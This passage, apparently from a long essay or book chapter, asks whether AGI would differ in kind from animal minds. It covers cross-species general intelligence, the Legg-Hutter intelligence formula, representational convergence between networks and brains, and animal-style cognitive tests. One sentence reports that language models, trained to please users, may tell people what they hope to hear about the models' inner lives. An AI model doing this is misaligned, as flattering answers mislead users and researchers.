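Even when scores on all the tests are positively correlated, the cause may not be one general ability. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this objection to Burkart and colleagues in their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Han van der Maas and colleagues have suggested that separate abilities help each other as a child develops. For example, a good memory makes it easier to learn words, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember a story. Scores would then be correlated even though the abilities started out independent. In animals, the explanation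 may be simpler. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that a single mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food, may explain success on several supposedly different tasks.

Even a strong general factor within one species would not put different species on a single scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* describes how scores vary in a population and doesn't measure how general any individual's intelligence is. Among delivery vans of the same model, for example, the badly maintained ones may be worse at accelerating, braking and starting in the cold. One could calculate a general factor of van condition from these correlations, but it wouldn't help compare a van with a boat.

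A machine's IQ score means less than a person's, because a person's score tends to go with other abilities. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests but had none of the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person.

### General intelligence across species

Placing different species on one scale of intelligence requires evidence that compares them. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools or extracting hidden food. They added published records of deception and corrected for some species being studied much more than others.

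Across 62 species, all five kinds of behaviour tended to go together. A single component explained over 65 percent of the variation, compared with the 20 percent expected if the five measures were unrelated. It still explained 53 percent after a correction for shared ancestry, which can make closely related species resemble each other. Species that scored higher on this component also did better in laboratory tests, with a correlation of about 0.6.

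This is much stronger evidence for a common scale than the correlations within species. But it doesn't put primates in a single line leading to humans. Reader and colleagues infer that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. They did not score humans. They also left out spatial memory, so they couldn't say whether it varies separately from the rest. They suspect that primates have a mixture of general processes and specialised abilities.

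Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, put much more weight on specialisation. They argue that skills such as tool use, cooperation and taking another's perspective evolve independently, in response to the problems each species faces. Chimpanzees match young children on many physical tasks, but usually don't follow a human's pointing gesture to hidden food unless they have spent a lot of time with people. Domesticated animals such as dogs do follow it. This makes sense if skills depend on a species' way of life, because wild chimpanzees compete for food and have little reason to expect anyone to show them where it is.

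Bräuer and colleagues also object to using humans as the standard, because researchers who do so tend to overrate skills that resemble ours and to assume that skills which go together in people go together in other species. Their examples rule out a strict single scale, on which a species that was better at one thing would be better at everything, but species that are better at one thing could still tend to be better at others. In the primate data, the correlations between pairs of behaviours ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, which is low enough to allow many exceptions.

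Neither result transfers easily to machines. Primate brains are built similarly, so a larger brain may improve many abilities at once. Training a larger network on more text may do the same, but it won't necessarily make a machine better at picking up an egg. To show that AGI belongs on the primate scale, researchers would have to find the same correlations between abilities in machines, or define a scale that doesn't depend on how abilities are correlated in animals.

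### A scale for every possible agent

Shane Legg, one of the people who coined the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in 2007. Their formula gives every possible agent, whether animal or machine, a single score for intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action after everything it has seen and done so far.
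- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
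- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20.

An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, with simple environments counting for more. The definition doesn't mention humans, brains or language, and it captures the idea that general intelligence means succeeding at a wide range of things. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out, though, that it is a definition rather than a test. It requires the agent's score after infinite time in each of infinitely many environments, and no program can compute K for every environment.

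The more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Suppose that on one reference machine a certain maze takes 10 bits to describe and a certain algebra game takes 13. The maze would count eight times as much as the algebra game. A machine with built-in commands for algebra might reverse the lengths, and therefore the weights. If a crow succeeded only in the maze and a language model only in the algebra game, the crow would score higher on the first machine and the model on the second.

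The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight in this formula because the number of bits is in the exponent. Translating any program from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference to the length of a long program, so for many purposes in computer science the choice of machine hardly matters. In this formula, however, a fixed difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

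In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any fixed behaviour that a program can specify, even pressing the same button forever, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores as close as one likes to the best score any agent could get. For example, the shortest program by far on that machine might describe a world that gives rewards only for pressing that button. Similarly, the ideal agent that comes first on one machine can come almost last on another.

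Nobody would choose such a perverse machine in practice, so the proof doesn't make every ranking equally sensible. Most people would accept a machine that didn't favor one kind of task, but nobody has found an agreed way to identify such machines. The formula replaces the choice of which abilities matter with the choice of a programming language, and that choice also affects the ranking.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an attempt at a practical test based on similar mathematics. People and some simple reinforcement learning programs did the same exercises, each through a suitable interface, and the people did not clearly do better. The prototype used simple patterns and included no social behaviour, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that it didn't measure intelligence properly. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on already knowing that people are more intelligent than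 the programs, which is the kind of ranking the test was meant to produce.

### How weights decide the ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call AI a strange intelligence, argue that for any model that scores intelligence on a single scale, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the scores.

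An example with invented scores from 0 to 1 shows how this can happen. "Manual control" here means skill in handling objects, which a crow does with its beak and feet.

| | Spatial memory | Symbolic reasoning | Manual control | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.1, 0.85, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.210 |
| Human | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.785 |
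| Language model | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.885 |

The ranking of a human, a crow and a language model can change with the weight given to each ability, even when the abilities themselves stay the same. With equal weights, the human comes first, then the crow, then the model. If symbolic reasoning gets 85 percent of the weight, the order becomes model, human, crow. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would put the crow first and the human second.

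Weighting abilities equally still involves a choice, because the result depends on how one divides them up. Splitting symbolic reasoning into algebra, logic and grammar would give it three shares instead of one. Hendrycks and colleagues made such a choice when they gave ten parts of cognition ten points each. Their choice is sensible for comparing a machine with a well-educated adult, but there is no reason to expect it to suit an octopus.

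Some conclusions hold whatever the weights are. In the example, no set of weights puts the human last, because the crow and the model can't both beat the human. The crow does so only if spatial memory counts more than twice as much as symbolic reasoning, and the model only if symbolic reasoning counts more than spatial memory. If a future machine scored higher than the human on all three abilities, it would come out ahead under any weights. We could then fairly call it more intelligent, at least in those three respects, without a single scale.

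The absence of a single scale doesn't guarantee that AGI will have a strange pattern of abilities. An AGI would by definition be about as broad as a person, so it couldn't have many large gaps compared with humans. It could match people fairly evenly, or match them in most things and far exceed them in a few. Only an uneven profile would give it a combination of abilities that no human has. The language model in the example is a long way from AGI if manual control counts as a cognitive ability, but much closer if it doesn't.

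The list of tasks matters here too. A machine could beat people at every task on a list that people wrote, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can beat another across all the environments a computer could simulate. For any behavior, some possible environment rewards only that behavior. Most such environments interest no one, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about real ones. People can't detect electric fields in water, as some fish can, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is unfair to call a language model unintelligent because it would achieve nothing in a desert without a power supply.

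They may go a little too far in treating the choice of weights as arbitrary, since weights can be reasonable for a particular purpose. A ranking for checking proofs can leave out manual control, for example, while one for mending roofs has to include it. But such a ranking shows only who is better for that job, which is much less than people usually mean when they say that one species is more intelligent than another.

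Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its environment, tools and companions, rather than to the agent alone. They compare it with the power to light a bulb, which belongs to a battery, a wire and a socket together but not to any one of them. They conclude that no single scale can measure different agents' intelligence.

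Context affects how well an agent performs a task. A language model that can run programs does arithmetic better than one that can't, and a person does it better with pen and paper than without. But one can still compare two agents by giving them the same task and allowing each the tools it normally uses. Barack and Jaegle say that a person and an animal may be equally intelligent at a particular task. Their argument supports comparing agents task by task more than it supports giving up comparison.

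Gopnik's claim that general intelligence doesn't exist seems partly right, since the evidence doesn't establish that one capacity underlies everything an intelligent being does. But some intelligences can still be broader than others. A person can learn both chess and cooking, while a chess program can learn only chess. So the term AGI still makes sense even if there is no single general ability.

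If Gopnik is also right that abilities can interfere with each other, some combinations may be very hard for one brain to have. A machine might avoid such conflicts by keeping two networks, one for exploring and one for planning, and switching between them. It could then combine the two abilities in a way that no animal does, without being better than every animal at either one.

### Maps of possible minds

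If intelligence has many dimensions, one can try to map the space of possible minds and see which parts are empty. Biologists have done this with bodies. In the 1960s, the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells by a few geometric properties, such as how quickly the spiral widens, and found that real shells fill only a small part of the range of possible shapes.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to minds. It treats cognition broadly, as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and draws three separate maps with three axes each.

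The first map covers living things without neurons, along with some artificial tissues and a few more complex systems for comparison. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development, meaning how much the system depends on growth. The map includes bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small moving structures that scientists build from frog cells.

The map of neural cognition is the most relevant to AGI, because it includes animals with nervous systems as well as robots and computer programs. Its axes are:

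- agency, or the capacity of a system to keep itself in existence by regulating how it interacts with its surroundings
- the complexity of interactions between agents
- computational complexity.

Animals range widely along the agency axis, from very simple organisms to humans. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interaction, while honeybee colonies have more individual learning and memory. Artificial systems already cluster in a region of the map that contains no animals. They have high computational complexity but far less agency than living things, and most have little social interaction.

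The remaining map covers partnerships between people and AI. In the text, its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, how much control the human keeps, and the depth of the exchange between them. In the diagram's caption, human cognitive complexity takes the place of human control. Early chatbots and household robots combine simple AI with little exchange. Large language models occupy a region of complex AI and rich conversation that was mostly empty before they existed.

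#### Why some regions are empty

Solé and colleagues give three kinds of explanation for the empty regions. Evolution builds on what already exists, so it may never have come near some workable designs. Physical limits, such as how much energy a design needs, rule out other designs. And engineers tend to build what their materials and methods make easy. The properties on the axes can also depend on each other, which produces clusters rather than an even spread.

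The explanation for the agency gap is more specific. An organism has to keep acting to stay alive, whereas a machine's existence usually doesn't depend on what it does. Its designers also normally choose its objectives. (Whether a machine could nevertheless have goals of its own is a separate dispute.)

Empty regions of the maps may still be possible to fill. Solé and colleagues think new designs could fill much of the empty space on the map without neurons. Language models filled part of the map of partnerships within a few years, and the researchers expect hybrids to fill more. For example, José Halloy and colleagues built robots that insects accepted as members of their group. Even when the robots were in the minority, they could change the group's decisions.

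These maps can suggest where to look, but they can't show how different AGI would be from animals. Anyone can measure a shell and calculate its place on Raup's map. Solé and colleagues, by contrast, place systems only relative to one another and say that their spaces are not metric, so the wide gap they draw between machines and animals has no definite size. They offer a formula for agency, based on how much a system's choices affect its continued existence, but they don't use it to calculate the positions.

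The gap also depends on the choice of axes. Because Solé and colleagues define agency as keeping oneself in existence, almost any ordinary computer program will score low on it, however well it reasons. On a map with an axis for language, humans and language models would be close together and other animals far away. Agency in this sense also has more to do with how a system exists than with how it thinks. A patient on life support can do little to keep themselves alive, so they might score low for a while, though their mind may be unchanged.

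AGI wouldn't be different in kind just because it had a position on such a map that no animal has ever had. Every system on the map has some amount of each property on the axes, so their positions differ in degree. One could in principle get from an animal's position to AGI's by increasing some properties and reducing others.

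## Whether artificial networks and brains reach the same internal solutions

Solé and colleagues place machines far from animals on their map of neural cognition, mainly because machines do little to keep themselves in existence. But such a machine might still recognise a dog in much the same way as a person does. If networks and brains arrive at the same representations, AGI may be less new in its inner workings than its origin suggests. Researchers can investigate this by recording what happens inside both.

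### How to compare two systems

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same items, measure how similar each system's responses are to the two items in every pair, and correlate the two patterns of similarity. They can't compare the responses directly because a network may turn a photograph into a thousand numbers, while a brain scanner measures activity at thousands of points, and there is no predefined match between the numbers and the points.

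Suppose the items are a brown dog, a grey wolf and a grey car. A score of 1 means a system responds identically to two items, and 0 means its responses have nothing in common.

| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wolf and car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with the brain | | 0.99 | −0.61 |

Network A's scores all differ from the brain's, but the correlation is almost perfect because the two animals are the most similar pair in both. Network B groups the grey things together, so its correlation with the brain is negative. Three items give only three pairs, which could easily match by luck. Real experiments use far more items. A set of 872 pictures gives 379,756 pairs.

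Another measure uses only each item's nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the items (often ten) that each system represents as most similar to it, then calculate the share that appears on both lists. If three of the ten match, the item scores 0.3. The measure can also compare a network that processes pictures with one that processes captions, because each caption belongs to a picture.

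### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to those shadows, and think networks are gradually recovering the reality behind them.

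Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text more closely matched the vision models in which items they represented as similar, even though the language models had learned only from text.

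"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have less room to differ. It also suggests that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some networks learn by working out which observations occur together, such as two moments from the same film. The best solution for a common type of learner gives two observations *a* and *b* this similarity, apart from a constant:

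similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together, while P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. If dogs and leads each appear in 10 percent of scenes and appear together in 5 percent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is positive. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, the probabilities are identical for pictures and sentences, and networks trained on either should end up with the same similarities.

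Huh and colleagues point out that pictures and sentences can't always convey the same information. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse. They also admit that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their argument doesn't cover systems built for one narrow purpose, but AGI would be general by definition, so it should converge if they are right.

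"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### The Aristotelian revision

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two distortions. Networks that represent each item with more numbers can look similar by chance, especially when there are few items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

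Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They did this many times to find a threshold that unrelated items would rarely exceed, then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold

The correction reduces a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between agreement about neighbours and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85.

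Gröger and colleagues found that networks can agree about which items are closest to each other while disagreeing considerably about the distances, as two people might about the towns near theirs. They named this weaker hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since systems that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

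Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a huge one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, agreement remained stable. They concluded that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

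*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to differences in how strict the criteria are. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strictest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the loosest criteria.

Koepke and colleagues also found that better language models had stopped becoming more like vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models do continue to become more like vision models if the captions are detailed enough. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a broad test of knowledge. It did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning, so we can infer little from it about the ability behind the proofs of 2026. The highest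 agreement between a language model and a vision model was only slightly above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

### Comparing networks with brains

These results all compare machines with other machines, but *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) also compares them with people. Chen and Bonner broke each network's activity down into dimensions, meaning independent ways in which its response to pictures varies. One dimension might separate food from everything else. They measured how well other networks' activity predicted each of more than 200,000 dimensions, and how well human brain activity predicted them, using scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 pictures.

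Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. But the more widely networks shared a dimension, the better brain activity predicted it, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.68. These correlations were partly due to the fact that the dimensions accounting for most of a network's activity are easier to find in any system. After Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

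A network's similarity to the brain also seems to depend on very few dimensions. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions, the network's overall pattern matched the brain's about as well as before, and slightly better on average. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but brain activity predicted those much less well, so learning must account for part of the match.

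*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 162 models, using more than 22,000 pictures. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects, with a correlation of 0.74. They also better predicted which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76.

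Those correlations show which models did better but not how accurate they were. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted people's choices 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. People disagree about such choices, so no model could be right every time, but the shared dimensions still leave a lot unexplained.

*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, a 2024 preprint, argues that models and brains are similar in both vision and language because they converge on the same representations.

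It is less clear whether networks become more like brains as they improve. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that they do, with a correlation of 0.53 between the accuracy of vision models and their match with brain recordings. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that better vision models were more like one another and more like the human visual cortex. But *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared networks with the primate brain region that Mahner and colleagues used, and found that the trend reversed beyond a certain level of accuracy, where networks that were better at recognising objects were worse at predicting the neurons' activity. These studies used different models and recordings, so both trends could be real. If the reversal continues, AGI might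 see less like a primate than today's models do.

A network that predicts brain activity well may still work differently from the brain. Researchers often fit thousands of adjustable numbers to predict brain activity from a network's activity, and this flexibility can hide differences between the two. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that larger models might predict neural responses better while computing in a less brain-like way. It calls for stricter criteria and experiments that test causes.

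### Convergence on reality or on a human point of view

Where networks and brains really do match, the reason may be what they have in common, rather than that both have converged on reality itself. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that two systems share representations to the extent that they have similar senses, goals, experiences and limitations. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on, and that matters to it.

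On this view, image networks resemble people partly because people took the photographs, named the categories and chose the tasks. A bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so any animal that moves around may need to represent one.

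The two hypotheses make different predictions about how systems will differ. If there is one best model of reality, departures from it should be errors or signs of incomplete learning, whereas if representations suit a system's way of life, differences should be systematic and useful. Animals provide good evidence for the second prediction. Migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and mantis shrimps have 16 types of light receptor where people have three. Neither difference seems to be an error or a sign of incomplete learning.

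In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner found some evidence for broader convergence. Networks trained on different image collections, such as faces, objects or large-scale places, still shared some dimensions, and those shared dimensions were the most brain-like. But all the pictures showed the world as people photograph it. A more informative test would train a network on data from another animal's world, such as the echoes a bat hears, and compare it with both bats and people.

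### Grid cells in artificial networks

Navigation seemed to be a clearer case of convergence. In 2005, researchers in Norway reported that some neurons in a rat's brain fire when the rat is at any of many evenly spaced locations, which form a triangular grid across the floor. These grid cells probably help the rat track its position from the speed and direction of its movements.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, trained a recurrent network to predict the activity of two kinds of simulated cells from the speed and turns of a simulated rat. Place cells each respond to one location, and head-direction cells respond to the direction the animal is facing. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, but only if the researchers randomly silenced some units during training. An agent that used this network could also take shortcuts through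 virtual mazes. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in networks trained to track location.

Nobody had programmed the grids, so perhaps any good navigator would develop them. This looked like better evidence of convergence than temporal-difference learning, which had come from research on animals.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that interpretation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to keep track of position. About 90 percent learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed any grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers designed the place cells that the network had to predict. Grids appeared when each place cell was active at its preferred location and suppressed in a ring around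 it, provided these areas were the right size. Grids usually didn't appear with more realistic place cells. Researchers who already know what is in a rat's brain can keep adjusting such details until the network develops the same features.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose work was among those criticized, replied that their theory had predicted which designs would produce grids and which would not, so the networks without grids confirmed it.

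Later work obtained grid cells without having networks predict place cells. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues trained a network to have properties that a good code for location needs, such as keeping different places distinct, and it developed grids of several sizes, like those in rats. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grid cells from a few general constraints, including that the same movement must have the same effect on the representation wherever the animal starts, and that neurons can't fire at a negative rate.

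Tracking position is therefore not enough to produce grid cells, but it may be enough when combined with limits that brains have. Engineers can drop those limits, for example by letting an artificial network's units take negative values, so an AGI could navigate as well as a rat without anything like grid cells. This fits the view of Bosch and colleagues better than the idea that every capable system will find the same best solution.

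### Features that people can't see

Some of what networks learn has no obvious counterpart in human vision. Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 research Chilson and Schwitzgebel use as an example of alien reasoning, tested this by training a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, so slightly that people still saw a dog but a network classified it as a cat, and then they labelled it "cat". They made thousands of such pictures and trained a new network on them alone. It classified about 63 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, whereas guessing among the ten categories would give 10 percent. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats and the other categories.

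Later research has made the contrast with people less sharp. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, although the changes were hard to notice. In the same year, Ang Li and colleagues reported that the hidden features are of little use to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The features may therefore be specific to one training method rather than general to artificial vision.

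Mahner and colleagues studied a much larger set of features. They showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the pictures had in common. People found no pattern in 78 percent of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most widely shared. But the least shared dimensions contributed just as much to each model's pattern of similarities, so a model's resemblance to people and to other models leaves out a substantial part of what the model represents.

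Some of the unshared dimensions could be noise, and others could be mixtures of ordinary features that the method failed to separate, so they aren't necessarily alien concepts. Many neurons in animal brains also respond in ways that are hard to describe. Researchers would need to give people the same task with neurons before treating the 78 percent as peculiar to machines.

### Distinctions without a human concept

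Pierucci and colleagues make a mathematical argument about distinctions for which humans have no concept. They treat each possible pattern of activity in a network as a state, and define a property by which states have it and which don't. Three states allow eight properties, including the one that every state has and the one that no state has. In general, *N* states allow 2ᴺ properties.

If the number of states is infinite, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that there are too many properties to put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions, whether in words, equations or computer code, can all go in such a list, so some properties must have no finite description. A real network has a finite number of states, so one could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but that list might be too long for anyone to write down.

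Most of these properties are meaningless. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it reliably follows some regularity and plays a part in the network's computation.

One proposed test for whether trained models have any representations beyond human concepts is to look for an internal pattern that meets three conditions: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to explain its meaning keep failing or contradicting one another. In a hypothetical example, one feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that ends unexpectedly, and a late step in a program that changes the result. A person might call this "overturned expectation", but the model could be grouping the cases by something more exact.

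These cases are hypothetical. The lack of confirmed examples is only weak evidence that none exist, because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it inside the model. The unshared dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found would be a reasonable place to look, though someone would first have to show that changing them affects behaviour consistently.

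The third condition will always be hard to establish, because failing to find a concept doesn't prove that people couldn't form one. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, and now students learn it. People might likewise come to understand a distinction that baffles them today.

### What a match would show about kinds of mind

If an AGI's representations matched a person's as closely as two people's match each other, this would be strong evidence that the AGI did not categorize the world in a new way, at least for the items tested. It would not show that the rest of its inner workings were the same. The AGI might use the same representations to plan differently, and a system whose weights stay fixed could share an animal's representations without learning as an animal does.

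A match in patterns would also leave open what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, using the disjunction problem from philosophy. Some of a frog's neurons respond to small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but could be pellets thrown by an experimenter. The neurons could represent flies and sometimes respond to pellets by mistake, or they could represent "flies or pellets" and make no mistake. Both descriptions fit the same responses, so comparing responses can't show which is right. It may help to look at what the system uses these responses for. A frog uses them to catch food, while a network with the same pattern of responses might use them only to produce a label.

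Differences in representation are equally hard to interpret without a baseline. Chen and Bonner point out that little is known about which visual dimensions mammals share and which belong to particular species. Most of the brain data come from humans and macaques, both primates, so they can't show how a network compares with animals in general. Researchers could use the same pictures to compare people with networks, crows and octopuses. If the networks resembled people more than the octopuses did, it would be hard to argue that artificial vision is a new kind while all animal vision is the same kind.

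## What tests made for animals show about machines

Comparing behaviour across species is easier than comparing brains, and psychologists have done it for more than a century. Animals can't follow spoken instructions, so the tests use rewards, obstacles and choices. Researchers can set the same kinds of problem for a machine. If an AGI succeeded and failed on the same tests as some animal, its pattern of abilities would look less new. But psychologists have often misread animals' test results, and people can misread machines' results in similar ways.

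### Crediting an animal with too much or too little

In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans couldn't add but was very good at reading people. Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he took this as a signal to stop.

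Voudouris and colleagues, who defend the cognition thesis, also warn against underestimating animals. In one test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. In fact, the dogs were following the container, which distracted them from the treat. Later experiments that measured the ability in several other ways suggest that dogs do have it.

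Both mistakes happen with AI. People credited image-recognition networks with human-like vision until invisible changes to photographs fooled the networks. The magazine Asterisk suggests that language models make the Clever Hans mistake especially tempting, because developers train them to please people and the models are good at picking up what a user wants. Someone who asks a model leading questions about its inner life may get the answers they hoped for.

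Arithmetic tests have given language models too little credit. The models made many errors with large numbers, which suggested that they couldn't really calculate, but some of the errors came from how the numbers were split up. A model receives tokens, which can each contain several digits, rather than single digits. If it receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, the token 123 stands for 1,230,000, but in the number 123456 the same token stands for 123,000. To add the two numbers, the model can't simply line up the tokens as a child lines up digits in columns. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that models did much better when the digits were grouped from the right, as they are with commas.

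Early models also failed many mathematical word problems until users added "Let's think step by step" to the question, which let the models work through the problem in their output. Asterisk compares this to research on gibbons. Scientists once thought gibbons didn't use tools, because the animals ignored tools lying on the ground. But gibbons' hands, which are good for swinging through trees, are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them easily.

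Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is asked where someone with a false belief will look for an object. The child may fail only because the wording of the question is confusing. Similarly, a model that hasn't learned to answer questions may fail to answer in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. The book also mentions comparisons in which people got instructions and practice while the models got neither.

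People can also expect too much of humans. Most children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook on their own until they are 8 to 10 years old, though the task seems easy enough for any child when a crow does it. A fair comparison therefore has to test people too.

### The Animal-AI Environment

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory where researchers can test programs and people on the kinds of problems psychologists give animals. It consists of a fenced square arena 40 units wide and an agent one unit wide. The agent sees the arena from its own position and at each step can stand still, move forwards or backwards, turn by six degrees, or move and turn together. Green and yellow balls serve as food. Touching a red ball or a red area of floor ends the task in failure. The score falls steadily with time, which gives the agent a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal that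 hasn't eaten before an experiment.

Many tasks copy well-known experiments. In one, a piece of food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to find it. In another, pushing a block from one side knocks the food into a red zone, while pushing from the other side doesn't. In a third, the agent has to pull food out of a red zone with a U-shaped block, as an ape might use a hook.

In 2019 the arena's designers held the Animal-AI Olympics competition. They gave developers the arena and its objects but kept the 300 test tasks secret, so nobody could train a program on them. Most of the more than 60 entries used reinforcement learning. The winner, Trrrrr, trained for 70 million steps on exercises its developer had designed. The developer also rewarded it for moving upwards, so it actively looked for ramps.

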